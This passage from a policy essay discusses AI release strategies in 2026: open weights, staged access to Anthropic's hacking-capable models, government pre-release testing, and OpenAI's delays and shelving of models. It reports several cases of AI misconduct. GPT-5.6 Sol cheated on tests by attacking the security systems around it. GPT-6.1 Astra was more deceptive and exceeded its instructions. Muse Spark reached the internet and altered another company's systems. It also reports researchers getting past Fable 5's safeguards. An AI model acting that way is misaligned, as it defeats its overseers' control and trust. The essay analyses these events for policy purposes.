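Supporters of open weights who don't share Greenblatt's fear of takeover have more ordinary reasons, such as competition. Any company with servers can host a published model, so hosts compete and push the price towards the cost of computing. The Manhattan Institute thinks this is the main reason Chinese models are winning users.

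National independence is another consideration. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether a government could enforce a ban on open-weight models, and what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own technology. When the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, a hospital in Germany or a ministry in Kenya that relied on them would have lost access overnight, but would have kept any model whose weights it had downloaded. Closed models can be withdrawn, which makes them safer to release but less dependable for other countries.

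Open weights also help defenders whom nobody has vetted. In June 2026 about 200 organisations had access to Anthropic's strongest hacking model, while the company estimated that hundreds of thousands would probably need such tools. A small software project that lacks access could run a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers without showing its code to anyone. Attackers can do the same, and it's unclear whether they or defenders gain more.

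Hedlin accepts much of the worry about misuse, including how easily users can remove a model's safeguards, but wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Otherwise, he warns, it will cede open-weight development to China. His argument is strongest for models below any danger threshold, where an American alternative adds choice and little risk, and weaker for models above one, where it would give attackers a second dangerous model to choose from.

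China's government has promoted open-source AI, for instance in its July 2025 action plan on global AI governance. But Özcan and colleagues asked that same month whether Beijing might restrict publication to protect its strategic interests as the models improved. DeepSeek briefly posted a policy on dangerous models in December 2026, which suggests that at least one leading Chinese developer has begun to consider withholding weights for safety reasons.

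Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Kimi K3's release in July compressed a year of unresolved policy debate in the United States into one news cycle. Within weeks, the White House settled part of that debate by exempting American open-weight models from its new testing programme.

### How access to Claude Mythos widened

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but decided not to offer it to the public, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. About 50 partners could use it through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that before releasing the model more widely it had to develop safeguards that could detect and block its most dangerous outputs, and that it planned to try them on a less dangerous model. Willison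 found the delay reasonable because it gave trusted teams a head start.

Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that it was adding about 150 organisations. It chose organisations whose software many others depend on. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

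A week later Anthropic released the next version of the model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers that pass requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation to the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8. More than 95 percent of sessions never triggered this fallback.

Fable 5 therefore gives the public a frontier model for most purposes and a model behind the frontier, Opus 4.8, for dangerous ones. This is an unusually precise use of rank, because it holds back only the abilities that people worry about. The arrangement is safe only if Opus 4.8 is safe in those areas, and being one step behind the frontier doesn't establish that.

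The release lasted three days. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. After the government learned of this, it issued its June 12 order against foreign access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality.

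Anthropic replied with a marginal-risk argument in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reported that three weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. This is good evidence that the Amazon technique gave attackers little they didn't already have. It doesn't show that the safeguards would stop a better technique, and Britain's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a general technique in a brief test.

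Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but refused more harmless programming requests. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Fortune (2026) took the continued restriction of Fable 5 as a sign that officials were still wary of broad access to the technology. Officials apparently trusted a short list of known users more than the classifiers. The government lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

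### Government testing before release

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of the most powerful models. Before settling the details, officials asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners they approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

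OpenAI agreed and gave about 20 companies access on June 26, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), the government lifted the limits by July 8, and OpenAI released the model broadly the next day.

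In early August the administration finished its framework for such tests. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, as judged by benchmarks. Developers are to submit these models before release, though the process remains voluntary. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that the White House did not plan to publish the text. People familiar with the framework told Ramkumar that companies and officials might interpret "state-of-the-art" differently.

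The framework therefore uses rank to decide which models the government tests. Suppose that a year after GPT-5.6, a company finishes a model exactly as good at hacking, but several rivals are already better. Officials might not ask to test it, even though it could do everything that worried them in June 2026.

The exemption for open weights is harder to defend. As long as American open-weight models trail the best closed ones, a state-of-the-art criterion would mostly leave them out anyway. The exemption matters when one of them catches up, which is when testing would be most useful. Tech Policy Press makes this complaint about Meta's plan for Muse Spark 1.2. During a test, Muse Spark had reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Tech Brew suggests that the administration wants more American open models to compete with the Chinese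 ones. That would explain the exemption, but it would not make the models safer.

### Astra and the model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical for hacking, by several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's refusal rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once, which is why OpenAI also uses classifiers and watches accounts for patterns of abuse.

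OpenAI also tested Astra's own behaviour. It gave models very hard hacking exercises and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also began requiring an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use such a model.

On September 3, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations and said paying customers would get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

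Less than four weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model had done badly on alignment tests, where it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

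The decision concerned the model's tendencies, whereas most thresholds concern capabilities. OpenAI had just called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, and the next version was less aligned, so a model's place in a sequence is a poor guide to its conduct. A rank-based rule would also have handled this case badly. Under a two-generations rule, OpenAI could release GPT-6.1 Astra once two better models were out, even though it would still be just as deceptive.

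Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects that a private company made it. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. A company in more financial trouble, or with a less cautious safety team, could have released the same model.

### Why access widened

Developers may have widened access in 2026 because their safeguards had improved, defenders had had enough time to prepare, or rivals had caught up. The table lists what each company did and what happened beforehand.

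| Model | First users | Wider access | What came before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 partners, April | About 150 more organisations from June 2 | Several weeks of work with partners and the government |
| Claude Fable 5 | Everyone, June 9 | Withdrawn June 12, back July 1 | New safeguards before launch, another classifier before its return |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners, June 9 | Withdrawn June 12, back for some American organisations from June 26 | Government approval |
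| GPT-5.6 | About 20 approved companies, June 26 | Everyone, July 9 | Government testing |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations, September 3 | Promised to paying customers within days | Stronger safeguards before launch |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Nobody | None | Poor results in alignment tests |

Anthropic and OpenAI both say better safeguards made their largest releases possible. The evidence for this is fairly strong in the case of Fable 5, since the difference between it and the restricted Mythos 5 is its classifiers. Anthropic doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch, and outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a general way past the safeguards and found none.

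However, on June 2 Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. A week later, on June 9, it called its safeguards "robust enough". It may have finished the work that week, or the June 2 announcement may have been out of date when it appeared. The company may also have wanted to release the model soon and accepted a somewhat lower standard. In its launch announcement, Anthropic admits that it chose broad, clumsy safeguards so it could release Fable 5 quickly.

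Defenders had not finished preparing when Anthropic stopped waiting in June. The Glasswing partners had two months to prepare, and Anthropic reported that checking and fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. If hundreds of thousands of organisations need such tools, the 200 with access were at most about one in a thousand. The adaptation buffer explains why Anthropic gave defenders access first, but not why it stopped waiting when it did.

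Rivals had not clearly caught up either. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months of June. That forecast gave it a reason to hurry, both to help defenders and to win customers, though a company is unlikely to mention winning customers in a safety announcement. Competitors' models were an explicit issue in the dispute over the Amazon technique, but the government lifted its restrictions only after testing the new classifier.

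GPT-5.6 fits none of the three explanations well. OpenAI had planned from the start to release it within weeks, and 13 days of access for about 20 companies would not have given most defenders time to do much. The government wanted to test the model first, and it let OpenAI proceed once it had done so.

### Why the same lag is riskier for weights

A developer cannot use better classifiers to justify publishing weights, because the classifiers stay on its servers. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5 a year after launch, people would receive the model without them, which is close to Mythos 5, the version the company reserves for vetted defenders. Anyone with those weights could do much more than a customer using the closed model at the same age, even though the lag is the same.

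A mistake also gives attackers a dangerous capability for longer if the developer has published the weights. Suppose a released model turns out to be dangerous, it takes three months for anyone to notice, and defenders then need 18 months to prepare. The developer can switch off a closed model when it learns of the danger, so attackers have the capability for three months. If the weights are published, attackers have it for the full 21 months until defenders are ready. If both kinds of release carry a 10 percent chance of such a mistake, the expected exposure is 0.3 months for a closed model and 2.1 months for published weights. To make the two equally risky, the developer would have to cut the chance of a mistake to about 1.4 percent before publishing the weights.

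Switching off a closed model hurts honest users. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and defenders using Mythos 5 lost access for two weeks. But Anthropic used that time to change the safeguards. If it had published the weights on June 9, the June 12 order would not have affected anyone who had already downloaded them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints.

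A lag can reduce the chance of a mistake if people use the time to study the model. The commentary in AI Frontiers opposes keeping open models behind the frontier but accepts that risks are better understood for models behind the frontier than for those at it. Suppose a closed model has a hidden dangerous ability that users or testers discover at a constant rate, taking six months on average. The chance that it is still hidden after L months is e^(−L/6), which is 51 percent after four months and 14 percent after twelve.

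This benefit depends on how long people have used the model before its developer publishes it. Customers had used Grok 2 for a year when xAI published it. When Moonshot publishes a new model four months behind the frontier, people have had four months of experience with another developer's model and perhaps two weeks with Moonshot's. The new model may have different strengths and faults, which people have had little time to find. A rule that allows the release of any model twelve months behind the frontier does not distinguish between these cases. Requiring twelve months of closed service before publication would at least ensure that people had used the model before it became impossible to recall.
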